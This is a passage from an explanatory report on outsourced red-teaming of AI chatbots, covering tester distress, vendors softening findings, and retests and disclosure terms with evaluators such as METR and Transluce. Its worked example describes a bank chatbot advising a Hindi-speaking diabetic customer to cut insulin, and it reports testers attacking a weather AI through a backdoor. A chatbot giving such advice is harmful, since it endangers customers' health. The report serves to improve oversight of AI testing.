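Much outsourced testing, however, requires little creativity. Scoring answers or sending prompts from a script is very similar to content moderation. The comparison with moderation is therefore most reliable for testers who do this work, and they are the ones a large services firm can most easily supply in bulk. It is a poor guide to how a team of three experts would work over three weeks without a script.

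### Distress and the quality of testing

Moderators have developed post-traumatic stress disorder and related conditions from repeated exposure to disturbing material, and some have had symptoms long after leaving the job. There is little research on red teamers, but Gillespie and colleagues cite one study of people who work with harmful content for AI companies, which found that red teamers, moderators and data labelers face similar psychological difficulties.

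Red teaming also puts a particular strain on testers. To find out whether a chatbot would help a child abuser, a tester has to think of what an abuser would ask, ask it convincingly, and judge how useful the answer would be to the abuser. The essay warns that this can cause moral injury, which is distress from acting against one's moral code, and compares it to the loss of self that some undercover police officers experience.

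Nobody seems to have measured whether distressed testers find fewer failures or report them less accurately, but distress could have both effects. The sociologist Milagros Miceli told the Guardian that emotional numbing is a key characteristic of moderation work. A numb tester might unintentionally understate a failure by rating an answer "moderate" that would horrify a newcomer. A tester who hates playing an abuser might stop after two messages when the chatbot would have produced a harmful answer on the sixth. People who can't stand the work leave. Zhang and colleagues found that moderators build up specialist knowledge over time, for instance about terrorist violence, and a vendor loses that knowledge whenever an experienced person quits.

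A client can check whether testers have become numb to serious findings without much work, by asking someone new to rate the severity of a sample of old findings without seeing the original ratings. If the newcomer consistently rates them as more severe, the team may have become numb. The newcomer could also be overreacting, so a third person should review the cases where the ratings differ most.

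### What automation leaves for people

Companies automate red teaming to save money, run more tests and spare people exposure to harmful content. Zhang and colleagues point out that social media companies had similar hopes for automated moderation, and that early automation may have made moderators' work harsher. Employers expected moderators to keep up with the faster pace without more support, and software that wrongly flagged harmless posts could give them more to review.

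Automating the tests could easily make reviewers' work more distressing. Suppose software sends 50,000 attacks to the bank's chatbot, and an automated grader flags 2 percent of the replies as harmful. The reviewers then have 1,000 conversations to read, most of them unpleasant, whereas someone writing attacks by hand would have spent much of the day reading polite refusals. HIIG, a German internet research institute, notes that in content moderation, too, the cases left for people are often the most complex and distressing.

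Reviewers may also defer to the grading software, as the moderator with the yellow words did. If the screen shows "harmful: 93 percent" next to each conversation and reviewers have half a minute to judge it, they will mostly repeat the software's verdict. The vendor can avoid this by hiding that verdict until reviewers have recorded their own.

The other 49,000 conversations are a bigger problem, because by default nobody reads them. If the grader checks only for the client's nine categories, the advice about insulin will be among them. Reading a random sample of 300 would take 25 hours at five minutes each. If all 300 were harmless, the client could be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of the 49,000 were harmful, which could still mean about 490 missed failures. The readers should be free to report anything that worries them, since someone who checks only the nine categories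 would miss the same things as the grader.

Gillespie and colleagues doubted that AI would ever fully replace this kind of human judgment, and warned that automation could make the remaining workers less visible and divert money from supporting them. The evidence since then is mixed. In March 2026 Meta announced plans to use advanced AI and rely less on outside suppliers for moderation, which led to the cuts at Covalen. These followed about 300 redundancies announced in late 2025, according to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions. But Meta was still using hundreds of people for Cannes that April. *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe* (Burne, 2026) reports the former trainer's view that human reviewers remain essential, but this is one person's opinion.

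Zhang and colleagues would rather use automation to make people better at the job. An expert could invent one promising attack, then think of the next while software tries hundreds of variations. Software could also introduce new testers to disturbing material gradually, or turn realistic images into drawings that are less upsetting but still clear enough to judge. The proposals are sensible, but the researchers do not report trying any of them in red teaming.

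### Running a testing team better

The outsourcing firm Telus told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that it has a "comprehensive well-being framework" and offers unlimited wellness breaks. Two other outsourcing firms, Teleperformance and PartnerHero, said they were committed to their employees' welfare. OpenAI told AFP that it acts against contractors who break the terms it sets.

These promises are hard to assess from outside, and their value depends on the targets, since unlimited breaks do little for someone who still has to finish 1,500 items. Gillespie and colleagues argue that workers may likewise avoid counseling because of performance metrics or fear for their jobs. They criticize organizers who conclude that a red-teaming event was safe because nobody used the on-call therapists.

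The most useful comparison is with police who investigate online child sexual exploitation, who also see terrible material. According to The Psychologist's *Invisible workers, hidden dangers*, they generally have more flexibility and better support than moderators. They take breaks and turn to colleagues for help, while many moderators have to account for their time and feel unable to leave their desks for long. This suggests that employers can organize such work more humanely, though it does not show that better conditions improve the investigators' work. There seems to be no published example of an outsourced AI red team with good conditions and independently measured results.

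The client has considerable power over these conditions because, in Ahmad's account, it writes the policies, and the contract sets the volume of work and the time allowed. It could tell the vendor to count a report of an unlisted problem as completed work, and forbid the quality analyst to mark such a report as an error. It could make passing an answer take as many clicks as failing it, and count team discussions as productive time. It could also ask for the same named people throughout the job, though it would then have to pay for some idle days.

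Testers should be able to refuse topics they can't bear, and Gillespie and colleagues list such opt-outs as one way to protect them. But opt-outs can leave some harms untested. If nobody on a Bengali-language team is willing to play a child abuser, the vendor should find someone else who can do it or say in the report that nobody tested for that harm in Bengali.

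## Getting candid reports from the vendor

Even when good testers find a serious failure, the client usually learns of it only from the vendor's report. Before the report is finished, a team leader, a delivery manager and an account manager (who manages the vendor's relationship with the client) may each edit the finding, and the client's product manager may then ask for changes to the draft. Any of these changes can soften the finding. A tester who has seen this happen may not record the next one, which is one way vendor silence begins.

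The closest evidence comes from two people who worked for testing firms in China. There is more research on offshore software testing, where the vendors resemble Infosys and HCLTech, but the main studies are over ten years old and concern conventional software. These studies rely on interviews, surveys and observation rather than comparing test logs with final reports, so they explain why people hold back bad news better than they show how often it happens.

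### Pressure to let the defenders win

Red teamers call the people who defend a system the blue team. They are often the engineers who built it, so every successful attack gives them more work.

Both of the outsourced red teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed described pressure to go easy on the blue team. One said his boss had implied early on that the red team should not be too harsh. On the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that they should let the blue team win to save a lot of trouble later. The blue team usually had more people, which added to the social pressure. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers.

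The other man tested weather prediction software. His team first produced fake reports of weather disasters with some entertaining touches, and the leaders who saw them thought they might work as social media promotion. The team also got in through a backdoor and paused the sensors linked to the AI system. The defenders, or blue team, could not fix this because the flaw lay in the system's basic design. The leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop the attacks, and several of them later suggested that this way of testing was unsustainable. "They want the blue team to win," he told the researchers.

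Ren and colleagues often leave it unclear whether such pressure came from the vendor's managers or the client's. They describe the people who were furious about the weather test as "leadership" in their findings but as clients in their discussion. The boss who hinted on the fifth day sounds like a manager at the vendor, but the same tester also spoke of "the company's internal product testing", so even that is uncertain. If the vendor's manager gave the hint, the client paid for a real attack and may not have known that it got a gentler one. If the client's leaders gave it, they knew the result was weaker than it looked, but it could still mislead their colleagues, customers or regulators.

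Two people's accounts are too few to show how common this is. They also don't cover the final report, so they are evidence of pressure to soften findings but not of what the client read.

Employees who test their own company's products feel some of the same pressure. A woman who tested a virtual try-on app for clothes and makeup said the early results fell short of Apple's App Store requirements. She described a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. This is milder than an order to stop, but it suggests that a client can't avoid the problem just by keeping the work in-house.

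Late testing is part of the problem. Eleven participants described red teaming that began only after the developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes happened just before release. By then, fixing a flaw in the basic design may take months and cause the developers to miss the launch date. They would mind the same finding much less at the prototype stage, when fixing the flaw might take only a week.

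Two testers also described working from lists of forbidden words, although neither worked for an outsourcing firm. One worked for a social media platform that used AI to comment on people's posts. Each of the four members of his team watched for a different set of keywords, and their discussions never went beyond those words. The other was an outside expert who tested a government chatbot. He received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them.

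Results from a keyword list are hard to soften because a forbidden word either appears in the answer or does not. But a chatbot could tell a teenager how to hide an eating disorder without using any word on the list, and the tester would have nothing to report. A bank in London or Mumbai could not use these particular lists unchanged, but companies anywhere could easily start testing only what a regulator is likely to punish. An engineer at an e-commerce company told the researchers that the company did not want to be the least compliant in AI safety but would "aim to be the second least". A company with that goal has little reason to want a report on harms that its regulator ignores.

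### What offshore software testers hold back

Poston, Simon and Jain (2010) give the most detailed account of a client and its testing vendors in *Client Communication Practices in Managing Relationships with Offshore Vendors*. They studied a Fortune 500 company that wrote much of its own software and paid three Indian vendors to help test it before release. In 2006 and 2007, they interviewed 12 people who worked for the client and only two who worked for a vendor, so the study's information about the vendors is mostly the client's view.

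The researchers chose this company because it had a reputation for outsourcing well. Its managers' average satisfaction with the vendors also rose from 4.07 to 4.92 on a six-point scale over about a year. The problems they described therefore arose in relationships that the client considered successful. The published ratings cover whether vendors kept to schedule, passed on knowledge and suggested improvements, but not whether they reported bad news promptly, so a vendor could have scored well while keeping quiet about its mistakes.

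Money was one source of strain. The client's head of testing acknowledged that the company sometimes demanded a lot for a fixed price and might also ask vendors to find ways to lower that price. A test lead said the client might encourage a vendor to run fewer tests. That can be sensible if the tests duplicate one another. But the client also decides on the next contract, so the vendor will find it awkward to reply that the remaining tests are too few.

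Vendors sometimes absorbed extra work to protect the client relationship. One client manager said a vendor's representative would price a job for two people, then rotate more people onto it to finish the work. The representative might not tell the vendor's own management, so both the client and the vendor's executives could be misled about what the testing cost.

Client managers also complained that when a vendor's employee made a mistake and did not mention it, the client found out much later. One manager had repeatedly told a vendor's staff to record defects and report problems to senior people, but said they "just hate to enter a defect" because someone would get angry. The manager did not say who, but it may have been the client's developers, whose code contained the defect, or the vendor's own managers. Another manager complained of getting a "dilution of their problems" and not knowing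 what was going on until there were emergencies. That is close to softening, though the manager was talking about problems with projects in general, not test findings specifically.

In conventional software, problems reported late are often expensive to fix. In AI testing, a failure reported late may also be impossible to reproduce if the client has changed the model or its instructions since the tester saw it.

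*Mitigating vendor silence in offshore outsourcing* (Jain, Simon and Poston, 2011), by the same three researchers, names the problem "vendor silence" and develops a framework for how clients can reduce it, along with three propositions about what to do. The paper argues that the client's measures make the vendor more open partly through cultural adaptation, as the two sides get used to each other's ways.

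This is plausible, because a weekly call will not achieve much if the tester hears every question as criticism. But the propositions are suggestions for clients, and their effects haven't been measured, so a client can't tell from them how much more candid its vendor will become. They also seem more promising when the vendor is silent because of a misunderstanding than when it understands the client perfectly well and is afraid of losing the contract.

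### Culture or dependence

The managers Poston and colleagues interviewed often attributed silence to culture. One said people in the United States are more open about mistakes, while culture in Asia does not support admitting them. Another said people in India tend to say yes without necessarily meaning it. An account executive had told a third manager that the client should take "we will try" from the offshore team as a no.

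The other explanation is that the vendor keeps quiet because it depends on the client. One of the two vendor employees in the study gave a version of this. He wanted to fulfill the current contract in a way that would win the next one, because without it he would have to go home to India, and nobody on his team wanted that either. Anyone in that position, wherever he grew up, has a good reason to avoid displeasing the client.

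If national culture causes testers' silence, the same testers should be about equally silent with every client, and moving the work to another country should help. If dependence on the client causes it, a vendor should be more candid with clients it doesn't depend on, and vendors in every country should be tempted to soften reports for their largest clients.

The mum effect is the reluctance of people on a project to report bad news. In *Mum Effect as an Offshore Outsourcing Risk*, Sajeev and Ramingwong (2010) tried to separate the influence of national culture on this reluctance from that of work experience. They surveyed students and IT professionals in Thailand, reasoning that both groups shared a culture but only the professionals had worked in the industry. The survey covered three of Geert Hofstede's cultural traits, including power distance, which is inequality based on seniority and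 status. It also covered three sources of the mum effect: fear of the consequences, communication gaps and team solidarity.

The professionals scored lower than the students on power distance, fear of consequences and communication gaps. The differences are hard to attribute to chance, even though, judging by the statistics, there were only about 77 respondents. Sajeev and Ramingwong conclude that reporting bad news may be less risky in IT companies than in Thai culture in general. This counts against the idea that testers' silence at work simply comes from the wider culture.

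Culture still seemed to matter. Among the professionals, power distance was strongly correlated with team solidarity (*r* = 0.7). The researchers interpret this to mean that people who feel far below their supervisors may protect one another. Members of a testing team might therefore not mention a colleague's skipped tests.

The comparison has weaknesses, though. Students and professionals differ in age and income as well as work experience, and people who are uncomfortable with hierarchy may be more likely to choose IT or stay in it. The survey measured perceptions, and a professional who reports little fear may still keep quiet about a defect when a large contract is up for renewal. The professionals were also Thai, and Indian testers may differ from them. Most importantly, the researchers did not compare people who depended heavily on one client with people who did not, so the study weakens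 the cultural explanation without directly supporting the explanation based on client dependence.

Research inside Indian vendors complicates both explanations. Shah and Harrold (2013), in *Culture and Testing*, followed two teams at one Indian vendor for four months, one working for a Japanese client and the other for an American one. The teams differed in their organization, expectations, testing focus and level of trust. Indian culture alone can't explain these differences, since both teams worked for the same Indian company.

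Shah and Harrold attribute the differences to culture in a broad sense that includes the cultures of users and software developers as well as national cultures. The client's importance to the vendor could also have played a part, because a team might well behave differently toward a client that brings in a third of the office's revenue. Because the two teams had different clients, one comparison is not enough to tell whether the clients' nationality, products or contracts made the difference.

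Shah's later dissertation, *An ethnographically-informed analysis of the influence of culture on global software-testing practice*, draws on three studies at different Indian testing vendors. Shah argues that dimensions such as Hofstede's greatly limit what culture can mean, a criticism that also applies to surveys like the Thai one. The dissertation instead describes four cultural models that emerged from testing software for foreign clients: Agreement, Trust, Flexibility and Global Software Delivery.

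If culture includes habits that people pick up while serving clients, a vendor's dependence on those clients could create some of its culture. Suppose a vendor loses a contract after a blunt report, and its managers teach new recruits to phrase things gently. Five years later the recruits may do so with every client, including ones that would welcome bluntness. A visiting manager could reasonably call this a cultural trait, though it would have started with the lost contract. Ethnographic studies can reveal such habits but can't measure how much of the silence they cause.

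The two sides of an outsourcing relationship may also explain the same problem differently. *The Rhetoric of Culture as an Act of Closure* (Jensen and Nardi, 2014) describes a software department split between Denmark and the Philippines. Danish employees blamed culture for failed collaborations, while their Filipino colleagues resisted that explanation and gave other reasons. The paper calls the Danes' explanation an act of closure because it ended the discussion. Both groups worked in the same department, rather than for a client and its vendor.

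Blaming Indian culture lets a client avoid asking whether its fixed price was too low, just as blaming the contract lets a vendor avoid asking whether its managers frighten junior staff. One observation from the Fortune 500 case suggests that managers sometimes do. When a client manager visited a vendor in India, testers kept coming in to introduce themselves, suggest ideas and describe problems, but they did not want the visitor to tell their management chain. Their willingness to give a client bad news in person doesn't fit well with the idea that Indian testers can't bear to displease a client. They seem to have feared going over their managers' heads.

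Dependence on the client is probably the better explanation for why a vendor softens its reports, while hierarchy helps explain why individual testers keep quiet. The strongest evidence for dependence comes from outside software, in the Gujarat experiment, where the same auditors were more truthful at plants that had not hired them. Culture may also contribute, and some managers with long experience of Indian vendors clearly believed it did. But a client that blames culture and moves its testing to a vendor in Ohio may still get softened reports, because the new vendor also wants its contract renewed.

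### One finding in four drafts

A softened report can be hard to spot because each change may be small and have a respectable reason. Suppose a vendor runs 1,500 prompts on a bank's chatbot. In 50 of them, a tester writes in Hindi as a customer with diabetes who has fallen behind on a loan. In six of those conversations, the chatbot advises him to cut back on insulin.

| Draft | Who writes it | What it says | Severity |
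|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tester | Harmful medical advice in 6 of 50 Hindi attempts (12 percent) | Critical |
| 2 | Team leader | Harmful advice in 0.4 percent of 1,500 prompts | High |
| 3 | Account manager | Harmful advice was rare | Medium |
| 4 | Account manager, after a call with the bank's product manager | Nothing | None |

The team leader wants all the findings on the same scale, so she divides each count by the total number of prompts. For this finding, 6 divided by 1,500 is 0.4 percent. But most of the other 1,450 prompts asked for account numbers, tried to provoke insults or had nothing to do with illness, so they gave the chatbot no opportunity to make this mistake. For the kind of conversation the tester tried, 6 failures in 50 attempts are consistent with a true failure rate of about 5 to 24 percent, which is far above 0.4 percent.

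The difference would matter to the bank. If 2,000 customers a year had this kind of conversation in Hindi, a 12 percent rate would mean about 240 dangerous answers. A reader who applied the 0.4 percent rate to the same customers would expect eight.

The account manager changes the number to "rare" because bank executives prefer plain words. One reader may take that to mean one case in a hundred, and another one in a million. The word "Hindi" is also gone, so nobody at the bank knows which language to check. The severity falls to medium because the vendor's template combines how bad a failure is and how often it happens in one rating, and caps rare failures at medium.

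The account manager then goes over the draft with the product manager, who asks for the executive report to include only high and critical findings. This is a normal request, since executives can't read everything. The insulin finding moves to a spreadsheet, and the final report states that the test left no critical findings open. That is true of the ratings in the third draft, but the tester originally rated the insulin finding critical. Because its rating was lowered, the finding is now missing from the report, and what the bank does with the rest of the report can't make up for that.

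Both explanations for silence fit this story. The tester may stay silent about the second draft because she would never correct her team leader, or because she has noticed that people who argue don't get the next project. The account manager may think bluntness is rude, or may be worried about the renewal. The bank would have trouble telling which explanation was right from the finished report, but it could block several of these changes without knowing.

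### Raw logs

The simplest protection is to give the client the raw logs, with every prompt and reply, the time, the language and the tester's first rating. If anyone changes a rating, the logs should keep the old one and record who changed it and why. Anyone with the logs could then recover the six failures and the 50 attempts within minutes.

Poston and colleagues describe a version of this for conventional software. The client and its vendors used the same testing tools, so the client could check the timestamps of the tests. The client could monitor tests that a vendor ran offshore on the client's own system, but it had to trust the vendor when the vendor used its own tools and uploaded the results afterward. The bank can run the chatbot on its own systems, so it can record the test conversations itself rather than wait for the vendor to send a copy.

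Logs are useful only if somebody reads them, and one manager in the study admitted that the company did not verify its vendors' work enough. To check for softening, the bank can pull out every conversation that a tester or the grading software ever marked as a failure and look for each one in the report, without reading all 1,500 conversations. If there are 80, reading them at five minutes each would take less than seven hours. Failures that nobody marked would need a different check.

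A log also can't record a hint from a boss. When leaders ordered the weather team to stop, a log would have shown only that the attacks ended. The report should therefore list any line of attack that someone told the testers to abandon, along with who told them and why. There may be a good reason, such as a risk to the live service, and in that case nobody should object to recording it.

A vendor could also use the timestamps to set quotas, which would discourage testers from spending time on strange answers. The contract should bar the vendor from using the logs to set quotas.

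### Severity rules fixed in advance

The bank and the vendor should agree on how to rate failures before the first attack, when neither knows which rule will produce an embarrassing result. Once the product manager has seen the insulin finding, any discussion about the meaning of "critical" is really a discussion about the launch date. For the bank's chatbot, the rules might be:

- Advice that could lead a customer to go without medicine, food or housing is critical, even if it appears only once.
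- The report rates severity and frequency separately.
- A failure rate counts only attempts at the same kind of conversation in the same language.
- Words such as "rare" and "occasional" appear only next to the counts.
- If anyone lowers a rating, the report shows both ratings and the reason for the change.

The third rule would have blocked the team leader's 0.4 percent, and the second would have kept a low frequency from lowering the severity rating. The last rule would still let the vendor correct an inexperienced tester who rates every rude answer as critical. Correcting overstatement is a normal part of a manager's job, and banning it would make reports less accurate.

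These rules are untested suggestions based on how the invented finding went wrong. They could be too strict. A critical failure that appeared once in 10,000 attempts would go to the bank's executives alongside one that appeared 12 percent of the time, and a report full of rare failures would be hard to use. Showing how often each failure appeared should help the executives decide which to deal with first. The bank should define severity by what could happen to the customer, because a list of forbidden topics would have the same gaps as the keyword lists in China.

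Earlier testing would help people apply the rules honestly. Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, partly because developers are more open to criticism while the system is still changing. The bank could hire the vendor for a week once it has a working prototype and again before launch. However, testers who spend months with the developers may start to think like them. A university researcher told Ren and colleagues that red teamers who know how a model was trained tend to attack it in the ways its developers expect. The bank could reduce this risk by adding one or two new testers for the final round.

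### A route past the account manager

Logs and rules protect a finding that a tester has recorded. A tester who is afraid to record it, or who sees it disappear from the final report, also needs someone to tell. The Indian testers were able to confide in a client manager only because the manager happened to be visiting. Poston and colleagues recommend regular site visits, even when the work seems to be going well, because they let the client see morale and conditions.

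A client can make candid reporting less dependent on luck. The bank's risk department could hold a short weekly call with the testers, without the vendor's managers, and give every tester, including agency workers, the address of a named person in the department. The vendor should also send the finished report to the people who did the testing, since the tester who found the insulin problem can't object to its removal from the report if she never sees the fourth draft.

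The named person should not work for the product manager, who may have asked the vendor to remove the finding. A contact in the risk department is useful even when it is unclear which side the pressure is coming from, as in the Chinese interviews.

Client managers have to make time to get candid reports. Jain, Poston and Simon (2011), in *An empirical investigation*, found that six of their project management activities changed substantially when a US company used Indian testing vendors. A manager who already supervises several vendors may welcome a short, tidy report and be reluctant to have another call with the people who produced it.

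The vendor may resist as well. Account managers exist partly to prevent confusion, and a junior tester who contacts the client directly may raise a false alarm or reveal another client's secrets. The bank can address some of these concerns by limiting the route to reports about the behavior of the system under test and sharing the technical details with the vendor once it has checked them. It should leave out the tester's name, although on a team of six a manager can probably guess who it was. The contract should therefore bar the vendor from punishing testers for using the route, and require it to explain to the risk department if it removes a tester from the job.

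## After the report: fixes, guardrails and disclosure

Suppose the insulin finding from the previous section (dangerous advice in 6 of 50 Hindi conversations) stays in the report after the vendor edits it and reaches the bank still rated critical. That alone doesn't make customers safer. Someone at the bank still has to decide that the finding matters, give it to people who can fix the problem, check the fix, and decide whether to launch and whom to tell.

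No client seems to have published a record that tracks the problems found in an outsourced AI test until they were fixed. The closest evidence is a review that the nonprofit METR did for OpenAI. The evidence on secrecy is more direct because OpenAI and some of its evaluators have published their terms, but these evaluators are not IT services firms. The best guide on vendors checking their own fixes is a rule from financial auditing.

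### Where a finding can disappear

| Step | Who can drop the finding | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Triage (deciding what to fix first) | A product manager who marks it as an acceptable risk | A decision, a name and a reason for every finding in the vendor's report |
| Assignment | A team that thinks the problem belongs to someone else | One named owner and a due date |
| Fix | An engineer who closes the ticket after a change that doesn't work | The change itself, linked to the finding |
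| Retest | A tester who repeats only the old prompts | Logs of the new attempts, with the version tested |
| Release decision | An executive who never sees the open findings | A signed list of what was still open at launch |
| Disclosure | A lawyer who decides that nobody outside needs to know | A note of who received the finding, and when |

Deciding who should fix a fault is harder for a chatbot than for ordinary software. The advice about insulin comes partly from the lab's model and partly from the bank's instructions, which may tell the chatbot to help customers reduce their spending. The bank's engineers can blame the model and the lab can blame the instructions, and both may be right. The bank may also not know where else it uses the same setup, so it could easily fix one chatbot and leave the same fault in others. In the Cognizant survey that Dhruvaraj covered, only 38 percent of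 respondents said they had complete visibility into the AI in their organizations.

A retest has to include enough conversations to distinguish a real fix from luck. If the repair did nothing and the chatbot still failed 12 percent of the time, it would have about a 28 percent chance of getting through ten conversations without a failure (0.88^10). With 50 conversations, that chance falls to about 0.2 percent. Even 50 conversations without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 6 percent, so the repair may have only halved the original rate.

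In the same survey, 82 percent of respondents had paused an AI deployment over security concerns in the previous year. The figure doesn't show how many of those pauses followed an outside test or how many ended with a fix.

### Seventeen recommendations to OpenAI

In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone could download and modify. Its researchers trained the model further to see how dangerous a malicious person could make it. METR (2025) reviewed their methods and made 17 recommendations. These were mostly about how to test the model rather than records of failures, but METR was able to track what happened to them.

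OpenAI told METR which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. METR then checked these answers against the paper OpenAI published. OpenAI counted 9 of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while the figures in METR's summary add up to 8. The difference may be a recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed. A bank and its vendor could similarly disagree about whether a problem has been "mitigated", especially if a fix works in English but not in Hindi.

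By METR's count, OpenAI implemented five of the six recommendations METR marked as highly urgent and three of the other eleven. That is roughly what sensible triage should produce. But OpenAI had limited the review in advance to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, so METR could not usefully recommend changes that would take longer.

The urgent recommendation that remained unfinished concerned the release decision. METR wanted clear criteria for when a model counts as "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI considers it much more dangerous. OpenAI first described a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biological and chemical risks in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders could therefore see that OpenAI had improved its tests, but could not check whether the results should have stopped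 the release.

### After the vendor leaves

METR learned all this because OpenAI reported back. A services firm has no particular reason to expect the same from its clients. The four phases HCLTech advertises end with a report and a completion certificate, and don't include a retest. Once the client has paid, the testers move to another job, and answering any question about the repair is unpaid work.

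Without a retest, the vendor doesn't find out whether its advice worked. If it recommended a new line in a bank's chatbot instructions and the line had no effect, it may recommend the same line to the next bank. The vendor also can't object if the bank tells customers that it has dealt with everything the testers found. The client can avoid these problems by including a retest in the original contract, with a date and a number of hours. A vendor that also runs the client's software may hear about the repair anyway, which is one advantage of the large firms.

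Sometimes there is no time to retest before launch. The UK AI Security Institute got access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its release in September 2025, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. If testers need most of a week to find a serious problem, the developer has a day or two to fix it and nobody has time to check the fix. OpenAI did better with GPT-4o, an older model. Its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes how the company gave more than 100 outside red teamers snapshots of the model over several months, at different stages of its training and safeguards. Testers who see several versions can notice that a fix has failed or broken something else.

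A model update can also undo a successful repair. The bank might fix the insulin problem in May by rewriting its instructions, then move in August to the lab's new model, which may respond to the same instructions differently. fathomai's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* makes the general point that a system that passed an evaluation last month may behave differently today. The vendor's report still describes the May system accurately, but customers are no longer using it.

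That is another reason for the report to name the version and settings tested. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* also lists the methods used to draw out the system's abilities among the details evaluators increasingly need to disclose. The bank should also keep the conversations that exposed serious failures and rerun them after every update, which software can do overnight. These reruns will catch old problems that return, but not new ones.

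### When the tester builds the guardrail

A client in a hurry may ask the vendor to build a guardrail against the failures the vendor found, and then to test that guardrail. Infosys BPM's work for the electronics manufacturer came close to this.

In the second test the vendor is judging its own work, and any new failure is embarrassing and may have to be fixed at the vendor's expense. The first test is affected too, because a firm that hopes to sell a guardrail gains by finding many problems before the sale and few afterward. Those incentives would produce a large drop in problems found between the two tests even if the guardrail were mediocre.

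Accountants call this a self-review threat. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars the auditor of a listed company from keeping that company's books or designing and installing its financial information systems. The main exception under the securities regulator's rules is for work whose results the auditor can reasonably expect not to audit. The ban applies without proof that the auditor was biased. It exists because the auditor would otherwise be checking its own work, and investors can't tell from the accounts how thoroughly it checked.

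Nothing similar seems to apply to an ordinary contract for testing a bank's chatbot. The AI researcher Rumman Chowdhury has criticized the wider practice in AI where "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. She was arguing for third-party evaluators, but the same problem remains if the third party evaluates its own fixes.

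The vendor can reasonably reply that a tester who knows the system fixes it faster. Someone who has spent three weeks attacking the chatbot knows that it goes wrong when debt and illness come up together, and a new firm might need a week to learn that. If the chatbot is already live, customers may keep getting bad advice during that week. The auditing rule also protects investors who rely on published accounts, whereas a bank that just wants a working chatbot may reasonably care more about speed.

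That is a strong argument for letting the tester build the guardrail, but a weak one for letting it run the final test, which requires much less knowledge of the system. Someone unconnected with the repair could write 300 new conversations about money and illness, in Hindi and other languages, and read the answers in about 25 hours. The builder should not see these conversations beforehand. If it has tuned the guardrail on the original 50, a clean result on those is little evidence that the guardrail works on others.

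The final test should also include harmless questions. A guardrail that blocks every message containing the word "insulin" would pass any retest for dangerous advice about insulin. It would also block a customer asking why the bank declined her card when she tried to buy insulin at the pharmacy. The vendor could still report a perfect safety score, and the bank would learn about the refusals from complaints.

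If the bank can't afford a second firm, its own staff could write and score the new conversations. The bank should at least make sure that the person who built the guardrail isn't the one who declares it fixed.

### What a tester may publish

A finding can also reach the public, but only if the contract allows it. The best evidence on such contracts is OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which excerpts the company's agreements with outside assessors.

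The testers sign nondisclosure agreements. One excerpt classifies both the tester's work product and the terms of the agreement as OpenAI's confidential information. The tester either keeps the right to use its results for noncommercial research or receives that right from OpenAI under a license, which implies that OpenAI owns the results in some of these contracts. The tester must submit anything it plans to publish to OpenAI for written approval.

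Confidential information also includes the outputs of any model version that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. Suppose a tester finds a serious flaw in an early version, and OpenAI repairs it before launch. The flawed version never becomes public, so under a literal reading the finding stays confidential unless OpenAI agrees otherwise. The public would then see the repaired model's good results without learning how much repair it had needed.

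OpenAI says it reviews assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several assessors have published detailed work after such a review. It offers to pay all assessors regardless of their results, although some decline. A vendor testing a bank's chatbot is likely to get worse terms. An IT services contract normally gives the client ownership of the work, and the client has little reason to let the vendor publish anything about a private test.

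METR's review of gpt-oss-120b shows how client approval can change a published review. METR reported that it made one material edit at OpenAI's request, which didn't change its conclusions. It removed a reference to differences between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version, because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. METR had used those differences to discuss how OpenAI followed up on the recommendation about clear criteria, so readers lost some of the evidence about whether a recommendation had led to a change, although METR was able to tell them about the edit.

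In September 2026 OpenAI published principles for outside safety assessments. Under them, labs would get time to fix findings before publication and could request redactions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Giving labs this time is reasonable when describing the flaw would help attackers. A client that adopts this rule should set a deadline, since otherwise it can delay publication indefinitely by not fixing the flaw.

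Two months later OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that staff from Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and the nonprofit research lab Transluce would work inside the company. The published terms for Apollo Research and Transluce can be compared with those of METR's earlier review.

| | METR, 2025 | Apollo Research, 2026 | Transluce, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Review of OpenAI's tests of one model | Six people for four months | Six-week pilot |
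| OpenAI's control over the text | Review and approval | May request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | May request redactions of non-public information |
| Other limits | Nondisclosure agreement | Anything learned from talking to employees needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
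| What the evaluator can disclose about the limits | Described the edit OpenAI requested | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | What access it requested and didn't get, and whether redactions affected its conclusions |

Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce sets out its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff.

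The last row is probably the most useful for other contracts. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work is an essential part of the agreement. A client can grant this right without giving up any secrets. If a bank's vendor could write "the client removed two findings from this summary", a reader would at least know to ask about them.

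Transluce will also give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes over access and redactions to that committee. A bank could do something similar at little cost by having the vendor send the full report to both the product team and the board's risk committee. The product manager could still shorten the version that executives read, but the risk committee would have every finding.

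Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, has a different role. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may be useful to OpenAI, but it is closer to a services firm's work than to an independent assessment.

### Employees who talk to evaluators

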